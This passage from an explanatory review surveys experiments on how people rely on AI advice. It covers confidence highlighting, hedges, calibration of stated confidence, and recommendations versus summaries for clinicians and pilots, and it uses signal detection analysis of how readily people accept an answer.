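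Withholding the answer worked worst on the jars, where people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often (45% of the time). Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they also spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people who read the ordinary version. The house-price experiment had a similar problem when it hid the prediction. The extra effort may be worthwhile for someone who wants to learn the subject, but here much of it went into working out an answer the AI could have stated.

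The reasoning contained steps that readers could check. In one sample, GPT-4o estimated 887 chickpeas, more than twice the true number, partly because its calculation didn't account for the gaps between them. A reader could notice this omission whether or not the response ended with the total.

People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the logic questions, confidence rose more after wrong decisions about whether to follow the advice than after right ones (p = 0.02 across all groups). Among the separate groups, this pattern was significant only with highlighting, which was meant to make people more careful. Among people who had switched to the AI's answer, only the disclaimer group's confidence rose significantly less after a bad switch than after a good one. On the jars, confidence was linked to good decisions only when the answer was withheld, and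 the link disappeared among people who had followed the advice.

### Marks on numbers that people could look up

Coloured marks worked much better in a product-search experiment. Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, asked people to imagine running a delivery service and choose between pairs of SUVs. The better car had more cargo space for its length. Participants typed their own queries, but the researchers assigned the search tool and decided how its answers looked.

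Their first experiment, with 90 people, used no marks and compared a conventional search engine with a tool built on GPT-3.5. People with the AI tool took about 1.6 minutes per choice, compared with 3.4 for those with the search engine, and were about as accurate on four easy pairs. The fifth pair included a Toyota 4Runner, for which GPT-3.5 tended to report the cargo space with the seats up instead of down. On that pair, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the AI tool.

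What people asked the AI seems to have mattered. Of the 51 people using it, 30 sent a single query about the difficult pair, and 23 of them received a wrong answer and chose the wrong car. Most of those 23 had pasted in the whole question, while the seven who received a right answer tended to reword it. All 11 people who sent four or more queries got accurate information and chose correctly. There is little evidence about what people request, as opposed to what they are shown, and this result favours asking for the facts behind a decision over asking for the decision. However, people chose their own queries, and those who sent more may have been more careful.

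The second experiment, with 120 people, added the confidence marks. One group saw plain text, one saw measurements marked red if the model had given the number a probability of 50% or less, and one saw those in red and the rest in green. On the pair where the AI was likely to err, accuracy was 26% with plain text, 53% with red marks and 58% with both colours. Both improvements were statistically significant, and people rated the tool about as highly with marks as without.

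The marks helped because people searched again. Among those who saw marks and first asked for the full comparison, five of 24 sent a meaningful follow-up query on the second pair, where the AI was usually right, and 15 of 31 did so on the third, where it was often wrong. Among those in the plain-text group who started the same way, only two of 19 followed up on either pair.

Spatharioti and colleagues set this up to work well by giving the model the correct measurements for every query except the first one on the difficult pair. Its errors therefore tended to come with low confidence, and a second search would usually correct them. The experiment shows how people respond to well-placed marks, but it doesn't measure how often a model would place them well.

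Bo and colleagues also based their marks on token probabilities, so the colour itself can't explain why their results were worse. One likely reason is that their marks could reflect uncertainty about wording as well as facts. A word may turn red because the model is unsure whether to write "careful" or "cautious", which hardly changes the claim, whereas "47" and "39" cubic feet are different claims about the car. The other likely reason is that people in the SUV experiment could look up a doubtful number, while people with the logic questions had only the text in front of them.

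### A general warning and a mark on the doubtful statement

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A person who follows every answer also gets 80 right. If she then reads a general warning that the AI can make mistakes, she might reverse 20 of its answers. The warning doesn't identify which answers are doubtful, so if she can't tell either, about 16 of those 20 will have been right and four wrong. She loses 16 correct answers, gains four, and ends up with about 68.

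Now suppose that the AI marks 12 of its 20 mistakes and eight of its 80 correct answers as doubtful. She still distrusts 20 answers, but reversing them now gives her 84 correct answers. The last column of the table shows the result if she can look up the truth instead.

| How she picks 20 answers to distrust | Mistakes among the 20 | Correct if she reverses all 20 | Correct if she looks up all 20 |
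|---|---|---|---|
| At random, after a general warning | 4 | 68 | 84 |
| By the AI's marks | 12 | 84 | 92 |

The same reasoning applies to the statements within one answer. If the AI ends its mortgage advice by telling the borrower to check everything with her lender, she has as much reason to doubt the interest rate as the early repayment fee. If it instead says it is unsure about the fee, she knows to read that clause of the contract first.

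The last column also shows why a general warning can help. Someone who responds by checking answers can only gain, apart from the time it takes, even if she chooses which ones to check at random. A warning does harm when people reject answers they can't replace with better ones. People also don't always react to a warning. The fact-checkers in the DeepMind experiment still followed wrong verdicts that came with one.

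### "I'm not sure, but"

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Some had no AI help, while the others saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four of the eight. For two groups, the researchers began a random half of the AI's answers with an expression of doubt, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than any other. Everyone could search the internet.

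| | Agreed with the AI's answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Hedges such as "I'm not sure, but" | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Hedges such as "It's not clear, but" | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges significantly lowered agreement with the AI and raised accuracy. Impersonal hedges had smaller effects in the same directions, which could be due to chance. In a further analysis, the accuracy gain appeared to come from less over-reliance on wrong answers, though some over-reliance remained.

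The hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, so they must have helped in another way. People who saw first-person hedges reported doing their own internet search for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones, but they were about equally accurate on both kinds (75.7% and 73.6%). This suggests that an occasional "I'm not sure" made people more careful in general, as a warning would. Caution helped here because the AI was wrong half the time, and it might not help with a more accurate one. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system.

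The opening words of an answer can greatly affect how often people rely on it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured this with answers to trivia questions. The reliance rate was 4% after "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% after "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% after "I'm pretty confident it's". Few people writing a prompt would expect the last two to differ so much. The hedges in the medical experiment had a far smaller effect, perhaps because a full explanation with links to sources followed them.

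People also disagree about what a confidence label means. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight users of AI chatbots. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was right, while others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate or came from its source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had already checked, so she wouldn't need to.

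In the same project, 5,151 people each rated one chatbot answer about a house plant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. The wrong answer about the drug recommended five times the usual starting dose. Most participants also saw a statement of high or low confidence, which the researchers had assigned without regard to whether the answer was right. On a five-point scale of accuracy, answers with high-confidence statements averaged 3.77 and those with low-confidence statements averaged 3.62. Right and wrong answers also averaged 3.77 and 3.62, respectively. The statements changed ratings of right and wrong answers by similar amounts, as one would expect from statements that carried no information about accuracy. Both effects were small, and even answers with low-confidence statements scored well above the middle of the scale.

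### When can people trust the AI's own doubts?

Few people seem to ask for an AI's confidence. Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 American chatbot users, and asking for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer. When someone does ask, the model usually writes a figure as part of its reply, and this figure may differ from the token probabilities behind the coloured marks.

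For these figures to help, the AI must express doubt more often when it is wrong than when it is right. The weight of evidence puts a number on this:

$$\text{weight of an expressed doubt} = \ln \frac{P(\text{doubt} \mid \text{answer is wrong})}{P(\text{doubt} \mid \text{answer is right})}.$$

In the invented example, the AI marked 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones, so a mark is evidence of a mistake, with a weight of $\ln 6 \approx 1.8$. Hedges placed at random and warnings attached to every answer have a weight of zero.

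People can use a positive weight to decide what to check first, but it doesn't always justify rejecting an answer. If the AI marked the same 12 mistakes along with 24 correct answers, the weight would still be positive, but two-thirds of the marked answers would be right. Reversing them all would lower the score from 80 to 68. A person who can't check should override the AI only where it is less likely to be right than she is.

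Researchers usually test whether a model is *calibrated*, meaning that it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives 70% confidence, and on 90% of those to which it gives 90%. A calibrated model may still not help a reader identify which answers to doubt, because a model that is right on 70% of questions can be calibrated by stating 70% every time. A model that states 95% when it is right and 85% when it is wrong separates the two perfectly, but a reader who takes the numbers literally will trust both. Ideally, the stated confidence would differ between right and wrong answers and also match how often the model is right.

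*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026) found that models were overconfident on average, especially on hard tasks, and underconfident on the easiest ones. Their confidence estimates are therefore most misleading on hard questions, where people probably need them most. Models built to reason before answering gave more nuanced estimates.

Choosing the most accurate model does not solve the problem. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to test the stated confidence of 15 leading models, and the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Several models had reasonable accuracy but did worse than a baseline of calibrated random guessing. For example, a model that is right 75% of the time but always states 100% confidence would get a Brier score of 0.25, where lower is better. Someone who guesses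 blindly among four options and states 25% confidence each time would get 0.19.

The failures are more extreme in weaker models. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that models that got only 16% to 29% of a set of ten-option questions right stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above their accuracy. Their stated confidence was also 25 to 60 points above the confidence implied by their token probabilities. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models often state nearly maximum confidence whether or not they are right, and a confidence score that hardly ever changes can't help users find mistakes.

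A model can contain good information about how likely it is to be right even when the confidence it states is poorly calibrated. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found a well-calibrated signal of accuracy in models' internal activity, but it was almost unrelated to the confidence they stated. Adjusting the stated figure to match that signal reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. This adjustment requires access to the model's internals, so an ordinary user can't make it by rewording a question.

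Even an accurate confidence figure for a whole answer may not help the borrower decide what to do next. If the AI is 70% confident that the fixed rate is the better choice, the uncertainty could be about future interest rates, which nobody can look up, or about the early repayment fee, which she can check in her contract.

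## Emergency physicians: a summary of the patient against a recommended treatment

Doctors who treat badly injured children are highly trained but have very little time, unlike most participants in the experiments so far, who had no special training and little reason to hurry. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI helps these doctors more by summarising what the team has found or by also recommending a treatment.

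Before designing the displays, the researchers asked 19 physicians at a children's hospital what an AI system should tell them when a patient might need a blood transfusion. Seventeen wanted a recommendation and 15 wanted the patient information behind it, but only three wanted to know how well the model performed. The researchers then sketched several layouts, including one based on Miller's idea of separating the findings for an intervention from those against it. Several of the nine physicians they interviewed preferred a layout that highlighted abnormal findings and changes over time, and the researchers based the final design on that preference.

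The experiment therefore tested a summary of findings, which is closer to raw evidence than a list of pros and cons, although highlighting abnormal findings gives them more weight. Low blood pressure would be highlighted, for example, but the doctor still had to judge whether it meant the child needed blood.

Thirty-five clinicians from six American health systems took part online. Only ten were emergency physicians, while twenty worked in surgery and five in critical care. Each went through 12 cases based on real children. A voice reported the child's injuries and vital signs for about a minute and a half, and the clinicians had until 30 seconds after it stopped to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery.

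The clinicians had no AI help on three cases and saw only the summary on another three. On the other six, they saw the summary and, after the voice had finished, a risk score and a recommendation on each of the two treatments. Only the display varied, and nobody typed a request. The researchers simulated the AI by writing the recommendations from the known answers. Each clinician received 12 recommendations, three of them deliberately wrong, so the simulated AI was right 75% of the time. The clinicians knew that the AI could make mistakes but not how often.

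One participant had technical problems, which left 816 decisions by 34 people. Mastrianni and colleagues compared the conditions using odds ratios. An odds ratio of 1.80 means that the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high in one condition as in the other, which would take a clinician from 50% correct to about 64%. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

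| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary alone, compared with no AI | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation, compared with no AI | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation, compared with summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the summary with a recommendation was significantly better than no AI. The two AI conditions did not differ significantly from each other, so this result does not show that recommendations work and summaries don't. An effect of the summary alone was also harder to detect, because clinicians made only 204 decisions with it, half as many as with the summary and recommendation. No group saw a recommendation without a summary.

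### How much did the recommendations contribute?

Clinicians often decided before the recommendation appeared. In 134 of the 408 decisions in that condition, they answered and moved on to the next case without seeing the recommendation. In many of the other decisions, they chose an answer while the voice was still talking and did not change it. The table shows how often final answers were right, grouped by when clinicians chose them.

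| | Chosen while the voice was talking | Chosen afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Summary alone | 55% | 65% |
| Summary and recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The early answers were right 64% of the time in the recommendation condition and 55% of the time with the summary alone. Reading a recommendation cannot have produced those answers, because the two AI displays were the same while the voice was talking.

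The recommendation could still have affected which answers count as early. When a clinician corrected an early mistake after seeing the recommendation, the new answer counted as late, which removed a mistake from the early group. Adding these cases back, using the paper's counts, lowers the 64% to roughly 62%. Mastrianni and colleagues report no significance test for the remaining gap, which may be due to chance. Clinicians may also have listened differently if they expected a recommendation to check their answers against.

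The clearest sign of a recommendation's influence is a change of answer after it appeared.

| Answer before the recommendation appeared | Changed to match it | Left unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, and the recommendation was right | 15 | 51 |
| Right, and the recommendation was wrong | 2 | 29 |

These changes produced a net gain of 13 correct answers in 408 decisions, or about three percentage points. Accuracy in this condition was roughly nine points higher than without AI, so the visible changes account for about a third of the difference. The recommendations may also have helped people who had not answered yet. After a correct recommendation, 29 first answers were right. Of the 12 first answers given after a wrong recommendation, six were right.

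Counting shared mistakes overstates over-reliance. Clinicians saw a wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and ended up wrong in 34 of them, or 48%. They had already chosen 26 of those 34 wrong answers before the recommendation appeared, so at most eight mistakes could have come from following it.

Clinicians missed more opportunities by keeping their own answers. They saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions and still gave the wrong answer in 69 of them. Overall, they were right about 65% of the time in this condition, but would have been right 75% of the time if they had followed every recommendation. However, they had no way of knowing how accurate the system was, so this result doesn't mean that they should have followed every recommendation from a real one.

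The cases were also unusually hard. The researchers had picked children for whom a statistical model gave a borderline risk, and clinicians without AI did only slightly better than chance. On more routine cases, both good and bad recommendations would probably matter less. The answer key also has a weakness, because it treated the hospital's actual decision about neurosurgery as the correct one.

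### What the clinicians thought of it

Clinicians ranked the summary with a recommendation above no AI for both effectiveness and overall preference. They also ranked the summary alone as more effective than no AI (p = 0.05), although it did not clearly improve their decisions in the experiment. These rankings help predict whether doctors would accept a system, but they can't replace the accuracy results.

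Participants were divided on the recommendations. Eighteen said they had considered them, and 12 said they had ignored them. An emergency physician valued even wrong recommendations because a disagreement "forces me to stop and think". A surgeon found disagreement "discomfiting" and said it led to second-guessing. The surgeon trusted colleagues because their training was familiar, but did not know how the AI had been trained.

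A surgical resident worried that "we quickly start to anchor on the AI unconsciously". The resident expected to be more afraid of contradicting an AI in a real emergency, because they would assume it had learned from the best standard of care. Another resident thought ignoring a recommendation would be hard but possible, since doctors already learn to disagree with test results. Clinicians in the experiment rarely gave up a correct answer for a wrong recommendation, but they had no colleagues watching and no lawsuit to fear. Several participants raised both colleagues' scrutiny and lawsuits as concerns about real use.

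They worried much less about the summary, which one of them called "pretty objective". But a summary can also mislead, for example by drawing attention to the wrong finding. Mastrianni and colleagues suggest that a display also list what the team has not yet checked. Such a list could have helped here, because clinicians gave about half of their first answers before hearing any findings from the physical examination.

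### Pilots looking for another airport

Highlighted facts misled some experts in a flight simulator. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) gave 32 professional pilots three situations in which they could not continue to their destination and had to choose another airport, using a table of runway conditions, weather, flying time and remaining fuel.

Eight pilots saw only these facts. Another eight also saw up to three recommended airports once the problem occurred. A third group got no recommendations but could see the table throughout the flight, with possible problems marked in yellow or red. The last group saw these markings during normal flight and got recommendations in the emergency. The researchers assigned the displays. Pilots could sort the table and sometimes edit the system's criteria, but they didn't type requests.

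In one situation, a power cut closed Hamburg airport an hour before landing. The system's top recommendation was Hanover, the usual alternative. But many other planes bound for Hamburg would also divert there, and the system did not account for traffic. The researchers had told the pilots that the system considered only what was in the table. They counted how many pilots chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

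| Display | Chose Hanover without considering traffic |
|---|---|
| Facts only | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous hints | 4 of 8 |
| Hints, then recommendations | 3 of 8 |

Only the group given recommendations alone differed significantly from the pilots given plain facts (p = 0.02, one-sided, not corrected for three comparisons). The difference between six and four pilots out of eight could easily be due to chance, so the experiment does not show that hints are safer than recommendations.

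It does show how hints can influence an expert. Berlin was a good choice, and seven of the eight pilots who saw the facts without hints went there. Its runway was slightly wet, which the pilots considered harmless, but the system marked it in red. Many found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover even though he knew the runway in Berlin was fine. The system had not recommended anything to him, but the marking made the wet runway look more important than it was.

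In another situation, a passenger had a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe. The system favoured Casablanca, the nearest airport. The researchers expected many participants to reject it, because four pilots they had consulted beforehand preferred Faro or a return to Tenerife. But 31 of the 32 participants chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who had no AI help. Without those eight for comparison, the result might have looked like heavy reliance on the AI.

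Recommendations did not save time compared with hints. After an engine failure, pilots in all three AI groups decided about one and a half to two minutes faster than those with plain facts, though for recommendations alone the difference was just short of significant (p = 0.066). In the medical emergency, pilots with both hints and recommendations decided 82 seconds faster on average than those with recommendations alone, a suggestive but not significant difference (p = 0.073). Several had already picked Casablanca as a place to go in an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their plan. Pilots who had not prepared like this had to check the recommendation first.

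In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the most useful thing was having so much information in one place, which even the version without AI provided. Seventeen liked recommendations or wanted them added, and 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Everyone accepted the hints in principle, even though some of the highlights had pushed pilots towards Hanover. One pilot compared the problem to working with a first officer, who will probably agree if the captain names a favourite airport, so he preferred to let the first officer speak first.

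### Mentioning a treatment can be enough

A display can also influence doctors by mentioning an option they had not been considering. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, studied this in the treatment of sepsis, in which the body damages its own organs while responding to an infection. They followed six intensive-care teams on their morning rounds, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while deciding on four difficult cases, three of them with AI help.

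One of the seven displays recommended a treatment, and others showed a risk score, what was unusual about the patient, or what earlier doctors had done in similar cases. In two of them, doctors could select a treatment and see the predicted risk for similar patients who had received it. This is fairly close to Miller's idea of letting people test their own options, but the doctors chose from a menu instead of writing questions.

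For one patient, every AI display mentioned diuretics, which help the body remove excess fluid. Of the 19 doctors who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine decided to give them. Only one of the six doctors without AI considered them. The displays differed in what they showed about the drugs, and not all made a recommendation. One doctor said he would not necessarily have thought of diuretics unless the patient's breathing had got worse, but then found good reasons to give them.

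Sivaraman and colleagues did not measure decision quality, so we cannot tell whether the nine made a better decision. Drawing attention to a neglected treatment is one of the main purposes of a list of options, but a poor list would probably draw attention to a bad treatment in the same way. The size of the effect is also uncertain because the group without AI had only six doctors.

Information about other doctors' choices had a similar influence. One participant wanted to stop fluids and give diuretics, saw that almost nobody had done so for similar patients, and changed part of the plan. When the display showed no consensus, some doctors concluded that several treatments were reasonable and stopped looking for a single right answer.

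Facts about the patient could prompt doctors to investigate further. For another patient, the display flagged a history of heart valve disease, which can make giving a lot of fluid risky. A recent scan had shown no valve disease. Four of the five doctors who saw the flag looked for further evidence, decided that the old problem had resolved, and became more willing to give fluids, even though the flag had seemed to be a reason for caution.

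Doctors also said they had little use for advice where a guideline already settled the matter, except as confirmation. They were more interested in advice where experienced colleagues disagreed, such as over how much fluid to give. Several wanted to form their own impression before seeing the AI's. These are stated preferences, and a doctor may not recognise in advance which cases need a second look. Sivaraman and colleagues chose all four patients for their complexity, but many participants considered some of them straightforward.

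### Watching the video again

*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* describes a slower kind of decision. Over 18 months, researchers followed the development of a system that estimates an infant's risk of cerebral palsy from a three-minute video. Three clinicians at a Norwegian hospital tried it on nine infants, and they saw the AI's estimate only after deciding on further care.

At first the system showed only a single risk estimate for each infant. For the second infant it gave a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried and had planned another examination. One of them asked to see what the estimate was based on. The developers had expected requests for technical explanations. After watching the clinicians replay videos to settle a disagreement, they instead added a graph of the estimated risk for every five seconds of film. Clinicians could then replay the parts with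 a high estimate and judge the movements themselves.

The system gave a 76% risk for the eighth infant, whom the clinicians had considered low-risk. The clinician's first thought was "what did I miss?" She watched the video again and assessed the infant's movements further, and the infant did not do very well. The team still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy but decided to keep a closer watch.

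The researchers interpret the graph as a form of evaluative AI because it let clinicians compare the system's estimate with their own judgement. But it only gave a risk estimate and showed where in the video to look, without presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis. The clinicians supplied the reasons. When the graph rose near the end of another infant's video, they noticed a clenched fist there and assumed the model had detected it, though the model may have been reacting to something else. The researchers warn that such a display can create an illusion of understanding, leading clinicians to trust a system because they imagine that it reasons as they do.

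The study can show how experts used the graph, but not whether it improved their diagnoses. It does not report which of the nine infants turned out to have cerebral palsy. Two of the authors were also informants, and one of them may profit if the system reaches the market.

### What time pressure and expertise change

Time pressure seems to keep people close to whichever answer came first. Mastrianni and colleagues describe two experiments with people who were not experts in the task. In one, by Charvi Rastogi and colleagues, participants saw the AI's prediction first, and those with more time moved further away from wrong predictions. In the other, by Shiye Cao and colleagues, participants decided before seeing the AI's recommendation, and those with more time were more willing to adopt it.

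The trauma results fit this pattern. Clinicians decided early, then kept 51 of 66 wrong answers when a correct recommendation appeared. Letting people answer first under time pressure may therefore protect them from bad advice but also lead them to reject some good advice. A third experiment, by Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues, found that showing the recommendation first led to faster answers with similar accuracy when time was short. In a real emergency, however, an early recommendation would be based on less information, and a late one might arrive after the team had started preparing a transfusion.

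Time pressure also limits how much clinicians can read. The trauma summary did not measurably slow them down, probably because information was added to it as they listened. A full written case for and against each treatment would be much harder to use in the 30 seconds after a report. The pilots could study their hints before anything went wrong, and the infant clinicians had time to replay a video. The infant clinicians' extra work could be worthwhile because a missed diagnosis would delay treatment that helps most in the first months of life.

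Expertise gives people knowledge that the system may lack, such as how many planes will head for Hanover, but it helps only if they think of it at the right moment. Of the eight professional pilots who saw only recommendations, only two thought of the traffic, and both had set the recommendations aside to work out their own options. In the trauma experiment, training seems to have made people quick to answer and hard to persuade, which helped when the recommendation was wrong and hurt when it was right.

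Mastrianni and colleagues also report accuracy without separating unnecessary transfusions from missed ones. A display that highlights everything abnormal about a patient could make doctors more willing to treat, whether or not it helps them identify which children need treatment.

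## What accuracy does not show: evidence thresholds and learning

Unnecessary and missed transfusions count the same in an accuracy score, so a display could move doctors from one kind of mistake to the other without changing the score. People's accuracy while using the AI also doesn't show whether they have learned anything they could use without it.

### Skill and readiness to say yes

Signal detection theory separates how well a person can tell two kinds of case apart from how readily they say yes. Suppose Anna and Ben each judge 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects. Anna accuses 69 of the guilty and 31 of the innocent, while Ben accuses 84 of the guilty and 50 of the innocent.

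The theory assumes that each suspect leaves an impression of guilt of some strength. Guilty suspects make a stronger impression on average, but impressions vary, so the bell curves for the two groups overlap. *Sensitivity*, written $d'$, is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The *evidence threshold*, or criterion $c$, is how strong an impression has to be before the person says yes, measured from the midpoint between the centres. If $H$ is the share of guilty suspects a person accuses (the hit rate) and $F$ is the share of innocent ones (the false-alarm rate), then

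$$d' = Z(H) - Z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[Z(H) + Z(F)].$$

$Z$ converts a share into the point on the standard bell curve with that share of the area to its left. A share of 50% becomes 0, about 69% becomes 0.5, about 84% becomes 1, and about 31% becomes −0.5.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspects accused | 69 of 100 | 84 of 100 |
| Innocent suspects accused | 31 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
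| Correct judgements | 69% | 67% |
| Sensitivity ($d'$) | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Threshold ($c$) | −½ (0.5 − 0.5) = 0 | −½ (1 + 0) = −0.5 |

They are equally good at telling guilty people from innocent ones and almost equally accurate, but Ben accuses 19 more innocent people. In the model, each of them starts to accuse when the weight of evidence reaches $c \times d'$. Ben's threshold is −0.5, so he will accuse someone even when the evidence is about 1.6 times as typical of an innocent person as of a guilty one.

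Their accuracy is similar only because half of the suspects are guilty. If just 10 of the 200 were, Anna would wrongly accuse about 59 people and Ben 95, and Ben's accuracy would fall to 52% while Anna's stayed at 69%. The best threshold depends on how common each kind of case is and how bad each mistake is:

$$c_{\text{best}} = \frac{1}{d'} \ln\left(\frac{\text{share of no cases}}{\text{share of yes cases}} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}\right).$$

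If the shares are equal, the sensitivity is 1 and false accusations are three times as bad as misses, the best threshold is $\ln 3 \approx 1.1$. For a disease where missing a case is worse than a false alarm, the best threshold could be below zero.

### Word puzzles with and without a recommendation

Tim Miller, who proposed evaluative AI, has tested whether it affects this threshold. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) showed people sets of 16 words and asked whether a particular theme was present. The puzzles included words that suggested themes that weren't there. The 290 participants, all UK residents, did ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without.

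One group had no AI help. The others saw material the researchers prepared with GPT-4 and set to be right 70% of the time. Three of these groups saw a recommendation, alone or with additions, and one could explore evidence and uncertainty without a recommendation. The experiment varied the interface, and participants did not write requests.

| Form of help | Threshold compared with no AI | p |
|---|---|---|
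| Recommendation only | −0.19 | 0.002 |
| Recommendation with explanation and signs of uncertainty | −0.34 | < 0.001 |
| Recommendation with other interpretations to explore | −0.21 | < 0.001 |
| Evidence to explore, no recommendation | −0.09 | 0.137 |

Neither Brier scores nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. But people who saw a recommendation needed less evidence to accept a theme, even if they could also explore alternatives. People who explored evidence without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per puzzle, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

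Benk and Miller's results don't fully support their conclusion that people keep their own standard of evidence when the AI makes no recommendation. The estimated shift of −0.09 has a standard error of 0.06, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.21 to 0.03, which includes a shift as large as the one from a plain recommendation. The paper doesn't report a direct comparison between evidence alone and a plain recommendation. If all the groups were about the same size, the 0.10 difference between these two would also have a standard error of about 0.06, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.1. By the same rough calculation, evidence alone does differ clearly from a recommendation with an explanation.

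The label "hidden bias" is also debatable. The baseline threshold in Benk and Miller's statistical model was 1.16, which is very cautious. If that was typical of people without AI and their sensitivity was 1, they would have recognised only about 25% of the true themes and accepted 5% of the false ones. Lowering the threshold by 0.34 would raise those rates to 37% and 9%, which would increase accuracy from about 60% to 64% if there were equal numbers of true and false themes. By the formula above, a threshold of 1.16 makes sense only if accepting a false theme is about three times as bad as missing a true one. That may well be so for criminal accusations, which Benk and Miller use to motivate the study, but it is hard to see why it would be so for word puzzles.

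The group that saw only a recommendation and the group that saw a recommendation with an explanation also lowered their thresholds between the practice puzzles and the test. Benk and Miller call the recommendation a "moving anchor". Alternatively, feedback during practice may have taught people that they had been too cautious, although the group without AI got feedback too and didn't change its threshold significantly. Sensitivity improved in every group, most among people who saw evidence but no recommendation, but the paper doesn't report whether their improvement was significantly larger than the others'.

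The paper's estimates of individual thresholds must be noisy, because ten puzzles per phase, divided between true and false themes, leave only a few of each kind for calculating a person's hit and false-alarm rates. Someone who accepts no false themes has a false-alarm rate of zero, for which $Z$ is infinite, so researchers have to adjust such scores before using them.

Benk and Miller also claim that experts are as susceptible as novices. People who knew more about the task were better at recognising themes, but their thresholds were no different. This gives the claim some support, as does the finding that wrong verdicts influenced practised fact-checkers. But to show equal susceptibility, the researchers would have to compare how far a recommendation shifted the thresholds of people with more and less knowledge, and they report no such comparison. All the participants were lay people, and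 Benk and Miller themselves call for tests with experts.

### Lung scans: a higher threshold

AI predictions can also make people less willing to say yes. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), He, Li and colleagues asked medical trainees with no experience reading scans to classify 30 lung nodules as malignant or benign. Half were malignant. Some trainees saw only the scans, and others also saw the AI's estimate of the probability of cancer, an outline of the nodule and a list of its features. The AI's estimates favored the right answer for 25 of the 30 scans. The researchers chose what the trainees saw, and the trainees typed no requests to the AI.

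The paper reports accuracy and the share of cancers recognised. Since half of the nodules were malignant, readers can use these two figures to calculate the false-alarm rate and estimate the signal detection measures.

| | No AI | AI estimate and features |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 67.8% | 75.5% |
| Malignant nodules recognised | 79% | 71% |
| Benign nodules called malignant | 43% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 1.0 | 1.4 |
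| Threshold | −0.3 | 0.2 |

The AI made trainees more accurate and better at telling the two kinds of nodule apart, but they missed about eight more cancers in every hundred. Someone who looked only at accuracy would not notice this, and a missed cancer is usually a worse mistake than an unnecessary follow-up.

So recommendations don't always lower the threshold. The people solving word puzzles seem to have been very cautious without AI, and the trainees were rather quick to diagnose cancer. In both cases the AI moved them towards the middle. Perhaps people who see an AI's answers gradually adopt its balance between yes and no. If so, the direction of the shift would depend on the AI as well as the person, and designers would have to check which mistakes the AI tends to make.

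### Learning about food from reasons alone

A person who regularly uses an AI may also learn from it. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, tested this with questions about which of two meals contained more fat, protein, fibre or carbohydrate. Each question depended on one fact, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Participants answered three questions on each fact, the first without help, the second with some form of help or feedback, and the third, later, without help.

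The researchers measured improvement as the share of the possible gain that a person made. Someone who goes from 50% correct to 75% makes half the possible gain and scores 0.5. People who got worse have a negative score, equal in size to the share of their earlier correct answers that they lost. In every experiment, people also answered some questions where the only help was being told "Correct" or "Not quite". They improved a little on these too, so the table gives these scores in brackets for comparison.

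| Form of help | Improvement while people had it | Improvement afterwards, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and reason (251 people) | 0.34 (0.17) | 0.21 (0.19) |
| Own answer first, then recommendation and reason (268 people) | 0.39 (0.11) | 0.12 (0.16) |
| Reason only (221 people) | 0.42 (0.16) | 0.34 (0.14) |

All three kinds of help improved answers while people had them. But only people who saw the reason without the recommendation learned significantly more than people who had no AI help (p = 0.0007). They learned about as much as people who read the same facts as feedback after answering. Gajos and Mamykina repeated this experiment with a new sample and got the same pattern of results.

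They think people who saw only the reason learned because they had to work out which meal it supported. Someone who reads that milk is a significant source of carbohydrates has to find the meal with milk in it, but someone who also sees the answer can skip that step. People who answered first could skip it too, because they only had to accept or reject the AI's answer.

The experiments did not test a list of pros and cons, and the hidden answer was easier to infer than in the house-price task. Withholding an answer probably helps people learn only if they can work it out from the reasons with moderate effort.

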